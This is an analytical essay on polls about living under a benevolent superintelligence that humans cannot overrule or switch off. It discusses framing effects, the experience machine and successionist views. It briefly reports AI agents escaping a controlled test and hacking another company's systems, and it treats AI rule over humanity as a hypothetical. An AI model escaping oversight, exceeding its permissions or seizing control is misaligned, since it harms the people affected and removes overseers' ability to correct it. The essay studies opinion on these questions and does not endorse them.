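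Sixty-four per cent of respondents thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Seventy-three per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development, while only 5 per cent wanted development to go as quickly as possible. Sixty-four per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

The institute was campaigning on this question when it published the poll, and it released the results alongside an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories included Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes Tegmark as saying that 95 per cent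 of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted maximum speed. On the published figures, about 31 per cent of respondents were in neither that group nor the 64 per cent, and they may have wanted something in between or had no opinion.

The announcement and Fortune also described the 64 per cent as people who wanted proof of safety first, leaving out those who said never. The difference matters for the pet scenario because people who want to wait could still be persuaded to live under a superintelligence, while those who never want one reject that life however well it might go. The institute does separate the two groups for expert-level AI, which 17 per cent never wanted and 40 per cent wanted to halt until it was proven safe and controllable. About 70 per cent of these objectors (40 ÷ 57) would therefore accept it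 on those conditions.

PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports much more support for stopping superintelligence permanently. The gap may come partly from the answer options and partly from the difference between expert-level AI and superintelligence.

The pet scenario also meets only one of the two conditions in "safe and controllable", because the AI is safe for the people in its care but they cannot control it. Anyone who insists on both conditions would have to reject the scenario. However, many people may have agreed with the phrase because they assumed that an AI nobody controls would eventually hurt them. A poll that told them to assume it wouldn't could measure how many would still demand control, which would be much better evidence of their views on the pet scenario than the 64 per cent is.

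The strongest reasons people gave against advanced AI concerned extinction, the concentration of power, and humans being replaced or enfeebled. A benevolent AI would prevent extinction, but a critic of life as a pet would still expect enfeeblement. Other Americans have a milder form of this worry. In July 2025, the research company SSRS surveyed 1,005 adults for Elon University's *Poll*, and they expected AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035. They were considerably more pessimistic than several hundred experts about AI's effects on people's curiosity, creativity and ability to make decisions.

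However, the main attractions of advanced AI in the institute's poll were abundance and solutions to major social and scientific problems. The pet scenario has the same main attractions, so a person could find its benefits appealing but its politics alarming, much as the Germans did.

People are less hostile to AI in general. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 American adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, just after the Future of Life Institute's poll, and found that people saw both risks and benefits. The institute cites a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025 in which 44 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good and 38 per cent thought the opposite. Americans can be fairly evenly divided about chatbots and medical software and still agree that they don't want a company to build something it cannot control.

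They would also rather not leave the decision to AI companies. Around half of respondents in the institute's poll wanted international or independent scientific organisations to determine the direction of advanced AI. National governments came close behind the international scientific bodies, but respondents trusted AI companies and their leaders much less. People who would not trust a company to make this choice may be reluctant to trust a ruler that a company built, even if they like what it says.

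### An algorithm in parliament

Some surveys seem to point the other way. In a survey published in 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Fifty-one per cent of the Europeans were in favour.

| Country | Majority view | Share holding it |
|---|---|---|
| China | In favour | 75% |
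| Spain | In favour | 66% |
| Italy | In favour | 59% |
| Estonia | In favour | 56% |
| Germany | Against | 54% |
| Netherlands | Against | 56% |
| United States | Against | 60% |
| United Kingdom | Against | 69% |

The survey averaged about 250 respondents per country, so chance could account for much of the narrow leads in Germany, Estonia and the Netherlands. The gap between Spain and Britain is too large for that. The survey also came out before ChatGPT, when most people had never talked with a capable AI system.

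Even the Spanish result is far from support for life as a pet. If a parliament gives thirty of its seats to an algorithm, human members can outvote it, and voters who regret the experiment can back a party that promises to end it. In the pet scenario, the AI would control everything important, and people could not take that control back. Some respondents may also simply have wanted fewer politicians, whatever replaced them.

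This sort of willingness may still affect which future arrives. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires only that people hand over one task after another because a machine seems to do it better. A voter who would hate to be a pet might happily take the early steps, and with good reason if her member of parliament is ineffective.

Because views differ between countries, the other surveys may not represent world opinion either. Most of the detailed evidence here comes from the United States, Germany and Sweden, which together contain only about 5 per cent of the world's population. In an earlier study described by Brauner and colleagues, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people in eight countries. People in the United States, Canada and Australia were mostly worried about AI, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited.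 South Koreans stressed its usefulness.

Support for a benevolent AI may be higher outside the rich countries, because poorer people may have more to gain from a machine that provides medicine and food, and people whose governments already ignore them may feel that they have less self-rule to lose. But Kelley and colleagues asked about AI's effects in general, and being excited about a useful technology is weak evidence of wanting to live under it.

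### Expecting a future without wanting it

Surveys often ask people what they think AI will do, and readers can mistake these predictions for preferences. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024, which invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults and received 1,026 responses. About 34 per cent of respondents thought AI development would lead to superintelligent machines that humans could not control.

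The survey did not measure whether these Swedes would like such an outcome. Someone who hoped a wise machine would take over would have given the same answer as someone who dreaded it. Fors Connolly and colleagues describe the roughly one-third who expected outcomes like this as expressing concerns. That is probably right for most of them, but the survey did not establish it.

The same difficulty affects the groups into which the researchers sorted people. They used a statistical method that looks for clusters of similar answers, and found three:

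- About 47 per cent were "optimists", who mostly expected medical advances and better living standards and few of the dangers. Only 11 per cent of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- About 42 per cent were "ambivalent". Most expected medical advances, but also mass unemployment, damage to democracy and, in 65 per cent of cases, uncontrollable superintelligence.
- About 11 per cent were "sceptics", who expected little of either kind.

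A Swede who expected uncontrollable machines and was delighted about it would probably have been classified as ambivalent. There may be very few such people, but the method could not have identified them.

Fewer than 10 per cent of Swedish respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years, and another 11 per cent thought it was more than twenty years away. In the American poll a year later, 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five years, though a superhuman AI need not be uncontrollable. More Swedes expected machines to escape human control than expected them to do every job as well as people (28 per cent). These answers could be consistent if respondents imagined a machine that could outwit any government but still do some jobs worse than people. They may also not have thought about the two questions together.

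The German survey is more helpful here because it measured both what people expected and what they approved of. On average, respondents thought AI was somewhat more likely than not to escape human control within ten years, and they rated this as one of the worst developments on the list. Across all 71 statements, ratings of likelihood and approval were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two always rise together.

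Other surveys have asked only for forecasts. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an American survey in which people estimated the chance that, within 10, 20 and 50 years, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Such estimates help us judge whether AI will surprise people, but not whether they want it, since a person who puts the chance at 90 per cent may still hope it doesn't happen.

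People can also go along with a future because they expect it, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. The journalist Jasmine Sun spent weeks interviewing people in China about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), she describes the prevailing attitude there as pragmatic rather than optimistic. The job market is crowded, and people use AI because otherwise someone who does will replace them. Protest is also risky, so resistance is hard to imagine. If the same attitude affects what people tell pollsters, some of China's apparent enthusiasm for AI may reflect what people expect rather than what they want.

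### People who prefer AI to take over

A few people do want AI to replace humans in running the world. Sun, who has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies and spent time in their social circles in San Francisco, told 80,000 Hours about a man she met at a conference workshop. He complained that everyone else there was worried about what would happen to humans. He was more worried that humans would stay in charge, or as he put it, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" He thought that superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans do.

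Sun calls such views "successionist-lite" because they range from preferring AI rule to not caring whether humans stay in charge. She does not think they are common in AI companies. Her evidence comes from off-the-record conversations, so it cannot show how many people agree, and someone who talks like this at a workshop may partly be trying to shock. But she describes the people she heard these views from as prominent and influential.

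Successionists do not necessarily support the pet scenario. If they care mainly that more intelligent beings inherit the world, human welfare afterwards is a side issue, and Tegmark's "descendants" scenario might satisfy them just as well. Another influential person told Sun that people without work might wear virtual reality headsets and watch entertainment that AI had tailored to them. He said they would have no leverage in society but would be very happy. When Sun asked whether anyone really wanted such a world, the person replied that he was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with one another in a thousand years than in what happened to humans next year.

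His future has nearly everything the pet scenario requires, but he treats it as an afterthought. Someone who wanted humans to live as well-kept pets would at least have to care how well they were kept. Wozniak's remark about being the family pet comes closer to supporting the scenario, because it is about what people would get out of it.

Most of the AI researchers Sun describes have other reasons for their work. Many hope for cures, abundance and lives of leisure. Some believe that someone will build superintelligence even if they don't, and that they can influence the result by being at the forefront. Others want to secure their families' finances before AI disrupts everyone else's. People with any of these motives could help bring about the pet scenario without wanting it, and those who think superintelligence is coming regardless could even dread it.

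Such a small group would have little effect on a poll, but Sun argues that its members have unusual influence because so few people can build the most advanced systems. For example, she says the personal convictions of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about surveillance and authoritarian governments became company policy. If she is right, one successionist in charge of training a powerful model could affect the outcome more than millions of people who tell pollsters that humans should stay in control.

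80,000 Hours summarises Sun's view that a guaranteed income, endless leisure and immortality do not appeal to the average American. Medical and scientific breakthroughs poll better than anything else AI might bring. This fits the German survey, in which better health ranked first among all 71 statements. But Sun says people have heard promises of such breakthroughs so often that they now ask where the cancer cure is.

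## How firm are people's answers about futures they have never seen?

Most people polled about superintelligence have probably given it little thought, but they usually answer anyway because choosing from a list is easier than explaining that they have no view. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse examined survey answers that the same Americans gave to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

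If a fraction *f* of people always repeat a settled opinion and everyone else answers at random, the share who take the same side twice is

*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ 2.

This equals 13 in 20 when *f* is 0.3, so on this simple model only 30 per cent of people had an opinion to report. Converse's best evidence for such a model came from a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well after four years than after two, but they matched about equally well. He concluded that a minority held firm views on the question and that most of the others were more or less guessing. The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could make answers just as unstable among people who did have opinions.

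John Zaller gave a different explanation in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He thought that most people have many half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Imagine a man with ten thoughts about living under a benevolent AI, six favourable and four unfavourable. When a pollster calls, three of the ten come to mind at random and he goes with the majority. The chance that he answers favourably depends on what the pollster has just mentioned:

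| What the question brings to mind | Chance of a favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 67% |
| One of his favourable thoughts, such as a cure for cancer | 83% |
| One of his unfavourable thoughts, such as losing the vote | 42% |

His ten thoughts are the same in every row, so the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is presented rather than by its content.

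Neither theory makes polls useless. If people had answered at random, their answers would have canceled out, and the German survey's average rating for uncontrollable AI would have been about zero, not −45.8. But wording that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction can also move an average far from zero.

### Waking up inside the machine

Refusing to enter Nozick's experience machine looks rather like refusing to be a pet, and philosophers have run experiments on that refusal. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described a machine whose users would float in a tank and have any experiences they wanted, believing that everything was real. He expected readers to refuse it, and took this as evidence that people want more from life than pleasant experiences.

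However, anyone who refuses the machine is also choosing to keep the life she already has. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people tend to favour an option simply because it is the current one, which is called status quo bias. In one of their problems, described in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), people divided a budget between car safety and highway safety. They were more likely to choose a particular division when it was described as the current one.

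Felipe De Brigard applied this idea to Nozick's machine in a 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man apologises for a mix-up, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put the choice to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24, and told each group something different about their real lives.

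In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested Nozick's original experience machine scenario with first-year philosophy and marketing students.

| Version | Starting point | The other life | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, tested by Weijers on 79 students | Reality | Any experiences they want | 84% |
| De Brigard, neutral | Machine | A real life he does not describe | 54% |
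| De Brigard, positive | Machine | A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard, negative | Machine | A prisoner in a maximum-security jail | 13% |

Status quo bias seems to explain only part of the preference for reality. If it explained all of it, reversing the starting point should have cut the share choosing reality from 84 per cent to about 16 per cent, but in the neutral version the share fell only to 54 per cent. This comparison is rough, because the students came from different samples and Nozick's machine offered bliss, while De Brigard's offered only a continuation of the life they already had. With 24 people in a group, chance alone could also shift a result by 20 points. The prison version is weak evidence about status quo bias, since most people would avoid prison wherever they started. The Monaco version is more informative, because half the group turned down wealth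 and fame to keep a life they had just learned was fake.

Weijers also asked respondents what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what they would do themselves. In one version, Boris is offered a permanent place in a machine. In another, he learns that he has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, so neither choice is the status quo. In an early test, 48 per cent of 93 students thought Boris should connect when the offer was new to him, and 60 per cent of 124 did when he had lived both ways. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Weijers concluded that a later form of the half-and-half story gave no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to a good life.

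People who prefer their present life are not always biased, since they may have a good reason, such as wanting to stay with their children. Weijers reports an objection from the philosopher Basil Smith that people who leave De Brigard's machine may lose everyone they know. When De Brigard also told participants that real life was nothing like the life they had known, 59 per cent said they would stay in the machine. In Smith's own version, which stressed having to start again, 71 per cent of a more varied sample from two countries said they would stay.

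### Would people switch the keeper off?

People who reject the pet scenario today are also choosing to keep what they have. A pollster could reverse the starting point by asking them to imagine getting a letter from an AI that has secretly run the world since 1950. It has decided which wars ended and which laws passed, and their own lives have been exactly as they remember them. The AI offers to switch itself off for good, but nobody knows whether hospitals and farms will do as well without it. If 80 per cent of people refuse to put an AI in charge but only 40 per cent would remove one, much of the opposition was attachment to the present arrangement. If 80 per cent would also remove it, people care about who rules them, even if they never noticed being ruled.

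Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check in 2006, called the reversal test. Someone who thinks that less of something would be bad should ask whether more of it would be good. If she thinks more would also be bad, she should be able to explain why the present amount is right. Someone who objects to humans losing control of the economy could ask whether she would like voters to have more control than they do now, for example by setting interest rates in a referendum. She might have a good reason to say no, such as that voters know too little about interest rates to set them but should still be able to replace the people who do.

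The comparison with Nozick's machine is imperfect, because the pets lack power but their friends, gardens and illnesses are real. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points out that people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Even if he is right that contact with reality matters less than Nozick thought, people might still care a great deal about governing themselves.

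Caution also makes more sense in the pet scenario than in Nozick's thought experiment. De Brigard suggests that people refuse the experience machine partly because they dislike risk, as well as because of status quo bias. Nozick stipulates that the machine works, so anyone who worries about a power cut has not accepted the terms of the thought experiment. But an AI really could stop caring for humans. Someone who accepted life as a pet would also be choosing for everyone, including people not yet born, and could not reverse the choice. Refusing now may keep open the chance to accept later, which is a reason to favour the present even without any special attachment to it.

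### Small changes to a question about AI

Experiments show how much people's answers about AI can change with the description they are given. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each read three short texts, about a tax office, a welfare office and the assessment of prisoners for bail, which gave 3,594 judgements in all. Each text described, at random, human officials, an efficient AI, or an efficient AI with a serious drawback. After each text, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they felt that people were losing control over government decisions.

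| What respondents read | Average feeling of lost control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work, slowly and with some mistakes | 4.14 |
| An AI does the work quickly and cheaply | about 4.50 |
| The same, but the state can no longer manage without the AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but people can hardly challenge its decisions | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody can tell how it decides | 5.43 |

Forty-five per cent of people who read about officials scored above the middle of the scale, compared with 82 per cent of those who read that the state could no longer manage without AI. Between 66 and 71 per cent of respondents wanted less AI in government, depending on the drawback.

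The wording may explain much of these large effects. In the text about dependence on AI, the tax office is "at the mercy of the AI system" and its remaining staff could not trace a recent series of errors. The text about challenging decisions ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Respondents were therefore judging the AI's poor performance as well as people's lack of control over it. The three drawbacks also produced almost identical scores, as one would expect if people were reacting to bad news in general. In a pilot with 301 people, Wuttke and colleagues found that each text strengthened the specific belief it targeted, but a text could do that and still make people gloomier about everything else.

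The efficient AI without drawbacks is closer to the pet scenario. It raised trust in government from 3.21 with the human officials to 3.71 on the same scale, but also increased the feeling of lost control. Respondents could welcome the better service and still feel less in charge, much as the German survey would suggest.

People also fill in details that a question leaves out. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. In one experiment, respondents imagined that, ten years in the future, they believed a technology company's AI model could perceive and feel. They rated their support for the company's AI project from −2 to +2. The AI researchers' average was 0.52 when the description did not mention safeguards and 0.54 when it said there were some, but −0.60 when it said there were none.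 They had apparently assumed that the company would take precautions unless they were told otherwise. About 60 per cent of the public opposed the project when it had no safeguards.

A poll that describes a kindly AI ruler without saying whether anyone can switch it off may have the same problem. Some respondents will assume someone can, and will approve of a future where humans still have the final say, which is not the pet scenario.

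People's forecasts can depend on the form of answer they are asked to give. Dreksler and colleagues asked some members of the public how likely AI was to have feelings and perceptions by 2100, and the median answer was 60 per cent. They asked others to name the year by which this would be 90 per cent likely, and the median was 2075. The second group could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. Dreksler and colleagues also warn, citing Zaller, that people who have thought little about the subject may not give stable answers.

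The same survey contains something close to the pet scenario with the roles reversed. On the scale from −2 to +2, the public leaned towards giving AI systems with feelings the care that people give their pets (+0.40) and against giving them autonomy (−0.40), and the researchers leaned the same way. Respondents may think that machines deserve less than humans, or that free machines would be dangerous. But anyone who thinks care without autonomy is enough for a machine with feelings should be able to explain why it would not be enough for a human.

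Some changes of wording make surprisingly little difference to people's answers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI as if it were a person changes how people see it. Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like language. For example, one version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe. Participants answered questions before and after reading, and 815 of 900 passed a comprehension test on the articles.

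For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on twelve of the thirteen measures, including whether people thought humans might lose control of AI. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive. The articles about catastrophe made people much more negative about AI's effect on society. The evidence on whether they increased fears of losing control was inconclusive, perhaps because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading. If the later questions were easier to disagree with, they could have hidden a real increase in worry. The comparison between the two writing styles does not have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

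These results suggest that pollsters need not worry much about whether a question says an AI "decides" or "calculates". Hou and colleagues did not test the word "pets", so calling the humans that could still change people's answers.

### Can people practise wanting things?

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that having coherent preferences about the distant future is a skill that grows with practice. His example is to imagine the day when one's descendants are replaced. Someone who calmly accepts that humanity will one day give way to something better may mind very much once she pictures her great-granddaughter as the last of the family.

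The exercise might have revealed what she wanted all along, since the earlier question was about "humanity", a word that brought nobody in particular to mind. But Zaller's account suggests that the exercise may instead have made one unhappy thought so vivid that it crowded out the rest. If she had pictured the same great-granddaughter surviving leukaemia because an AI ran the hospital, she might have favoured AI rule.

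Researchers could test this by having people do both exercises in a random order and asking for their views after each one and again a month later. If people end up with the same view whichever scene they imagined first, practice has probably helped them reach a stable view. If their view depends on which scene they imagined last, the exercises are producing the answers.

Some evidence suggests that practice makes choices more consistent. In an experiment published in 2003, the economist John List gave people at a sports memorabilia fair one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If it made no difference which item they received first, about half should have swapped. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary collectors did, compared with nearly half of the professional dealers. But the dealers had made thousands of trades and seen how they turned out. A person who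 regularly imagines living in the year 2300 never learns whether she would have liked it, so her answers might become more consistent without becoming more accurate about what she would want then.

A preference that the exercise created could still be worth having. Nobody thinks a love of chess counts for less because it came from playing. But whoever chooses the scenes has a lot of influence over the result. An AI company and a campaign against superintelligence would probably choose different ones, and both could sincerely say that they were helping people think.

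### A better survey

A good survey of the pet scenario would ask people to choose between it and a specific alternative. A third of respondents might compare it with a future in which humans control superintelligence, a third with ordinary progress without superintelligence, and a third with rule by a human dictator. *contact with reality*, an essay on Nozick's experience machine, lists details that such a choice leaves open, including where people start and what relationships and duties they would have outside the machine. A survey question about the pet scenario would likewise need to specify whether people keep their families and friends, whether they can have children, and whether the arrangement can ever end.

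The description should give the benefits and the losses equally plainly, and avoid words such as "pet", "slave" and "benevolent". It might read:

> AI systems make the major decisions that governments and large companies make today. Everyone has good health care, a home and enough money. People live with their families and can have children. They can tell the AI what they want, and it takes this into account, but they can never overrule it or switch it off. They often cannot understand its reasons, even when it explains them.

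Half the respondents would start from the present world and decide whether to move to the imagined one. The other half would learn that they already live in the imagined world and decide whether to leave. Each person should see only one starting point. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* notes that people who saw every version would probably work out what the researchers were testing. A small extra group could read the same text with the word "pets" added, which would measure the effect of the word alone.

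With two starting points and three alternatives, the survey would have six versions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between any two of them, by the usual standard of statistical significance, each version would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 392 people,

or roughly 2,350 altogether. These should come from a representative sample.

Before choosing, respondents would answer a few questions about the text, such as whether people in this future can switch the AI off. If about 9 per cent failed, as in the study by Hou and colleagues, the researchers would need to recruit about 2,600 people to have enough who passed. They should publish the results both with and without those who failed, because leaving them out could make the sample less like the population. They should also let respondents say they have no opinion, and ask them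 the same question again a month later. They could then use Converse's calculation to estimate roughly how many had a settled view.

Telling respondents to assume that the AI stays kind may not be enough, because some will not believe it. The researchers could also ask all respondents how likely they think the care is to last, and ask those who refuse such a life whether they would still refuse if they were certain the care would last.

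## What has changed people's minds about AI so far?

Americans became much more worried about AI in the first half of 2023, and they have stayed worried. The cause is hard to identify because chatbots, alarming headlines and political arguments about AI all reached people at about the same time, and polls cannot separate their effects.

Opinion was already split before capable chatbots existed. In June 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov for a report they published the next year. Forty-one per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. People were warier of machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, with 31 per cent in favour of developing them and 27 per cent against. Thirty-four per cent expected such machines to be bad for humanity, including 12 per cent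 who expected something extremely bad, possibly extinction, while 26 per cent expected them to be good. The main surveys since then have asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable with these.

### The same question, year after year

The longest series on advanced AI is the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group, began in 2021. In a representative sample of Americans, support for banning the development of AI that could have feelings rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66 per cent for November and December 2024. Each wave had a little over a thousand people, so chance could nearly explain the four-point rise by 2023, but not the eight-point rise by late 2024. People also felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than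 in 2021, and 63 per cent in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

In 2024 the researchers put the same questions to a second sample from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and 57 per cent supported the ban. The nine-point gap between the two samples, which were questioned in the same weeks, is larger than the whole change over three years. Anyone who compared a 2021 poll from one recruiter with a 2024 poll from the other could have concluded that opinion had not changed.

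For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Swiss researchers Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both groups read the same definition of AI and considered seven kinds of decision that an AI might make or help with. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell clearly for four of the seven decisions. About three-quarters of the answers in 2023 still gave AI some part in the decision, if only as an assistant.

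Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the longest run of figures. Pew asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, and it has stayed within two points of that since. The share who were more excited fell from 18 per cent to 9 per cent over the five years.

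Other polls also show opinion of AI worsening, but at different times. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes in the Bentley University and Gallup poll had been improving for two years before 2026, when the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Pew's figure rose by two points over roughly the same period.

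The difference may come from the questions. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give Pew the same answer in 2026 even if she had grown more worried, but she may only recently have decided that AI will do more harm than good. If so, the number of worried people has hardly changed, but those who were already worried have become more pessimistic.

Nearly all of this evidence is about AI in offices, schools and phones. The survey questions about sentient and smarter-than-human AI are closer to the pet scenario, but even then people may not be picturing a distant future, because in 2023 the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years.

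### The news

Worry about AI rose in Pew's surveys between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. It had barely moved by the December survey, even though ChatGPT had come out on 30 November and a great many people had already tried it or read about it. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training anything stronger, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers also covered AI far more. Baumann and colleagues found that AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled.

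Any of these, or a colleague's story about losing work, could have frightened people. The Swiss study has the same limitation, although it asked identical questions in both of its surveys. Everyone in Switzerland lived through the boom, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They say the boom is associated with lower acceptance, which is as much as two surveys can establish.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned, saying that AI might be on course to wipe out humanity, and the heads of several leading companies said that AI development should slow down. If news changes public opinion about AI, these events should have changed it.

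Reuters and Ipsos asked in both August and September whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent said yes in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 per cent the month before and the highest share since the question began in March. However, the September poll had 1,277 respondents and, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* notes, a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is

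√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so there may have been no change at all. August is also a poor "before", because the break-in had happened in July.

In the September poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. The companies may not have caused this support, because many people already wanted a slowdown. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of autumn 2025, months before the companies' calls, 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone had proved it safe, though that poll had a different sponsor and used different wording.

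Other polls since the incidents show that many people are alarmed about AI. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent held that view and about eight in ten said it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether. There are no June results for the same questions, so these polls don't show how opinion changed over the summer.

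Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 members of a standing panel, taken from 22 to 28 June, just before the break-in. Pew could still put the question to the same people again and count how many have changed their answers since, but it would have to guess whether they changed them because of the hacking, the resignation or the midterm election campaign.

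### Using the thing

AI companies might hope that people will stop worrying about AI once they have used it for a while. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them every day.

The share of adults mainly concerned about AI rose from 51 to 52 per cent while 16 in every hundred adults started using chatbots. If starting to use a chatbot made a person 30 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned, the share should have fallen by about five points. Either using a chatbot reassures people much less than this, or something else worried people enough to cancel the effect.

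Young adults count against the hopeful theory that people worry less about AI as they use it more. They use AI tools more than older people do, and in 2021, 31 per cent of them were more concerned than excited about AI. Tynes, in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI*, puts the figure at 47 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. Their worry may have little to do with their experience of using chatbots. Seventy-three per cent of under-30s now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier, and they have most of their working lives ahead of them.

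Within a single survey, people who know AI well are often calmer about it. In the Prolific sample, for example, 64 per cent of people had talked with an AI or a robot, compared with 29 per cent of the representative sample, and the Prolific sample felt less threatened. But people who like technology are also more likely to try it. Pauketat and colleagues checked whether experience with AI, exposure to stories about it, age, income and politics could explain the difference in feeling threatened. Experience and exposure affected the difference in opposite directions. Together, the measured factors should have made the Prolific sample feel more threatened than the representative one, so its members were calmer for some reason the researchers had not measured.

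Some people also separate their own experience from their judgement of AI in general. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 50 per cent called AI good for them personally but only 42 per cent called it good for society. For example, a job applicant may like the covering letter a chatbot writes for them but object to many other applicants having equally good ones.

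An experiment could settle whether using AI makes people view it more favorably. Researchers would give a random half of a large group of non-users a free chatbot subscription for a year, then ask both halves their views on AI. The results would only cover chatbots, though, which people can stop using whenever they want, and nobody in the pet scenario would have that choice.

### Which party worries more

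The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but only because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. The table gives the percentage for each party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
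| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

In 2023, worry about AI jumped by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the cause probably had little to do with party. After that, worry fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats. Republicans went from being 13 points more worried than Democrats to seven points less worried.

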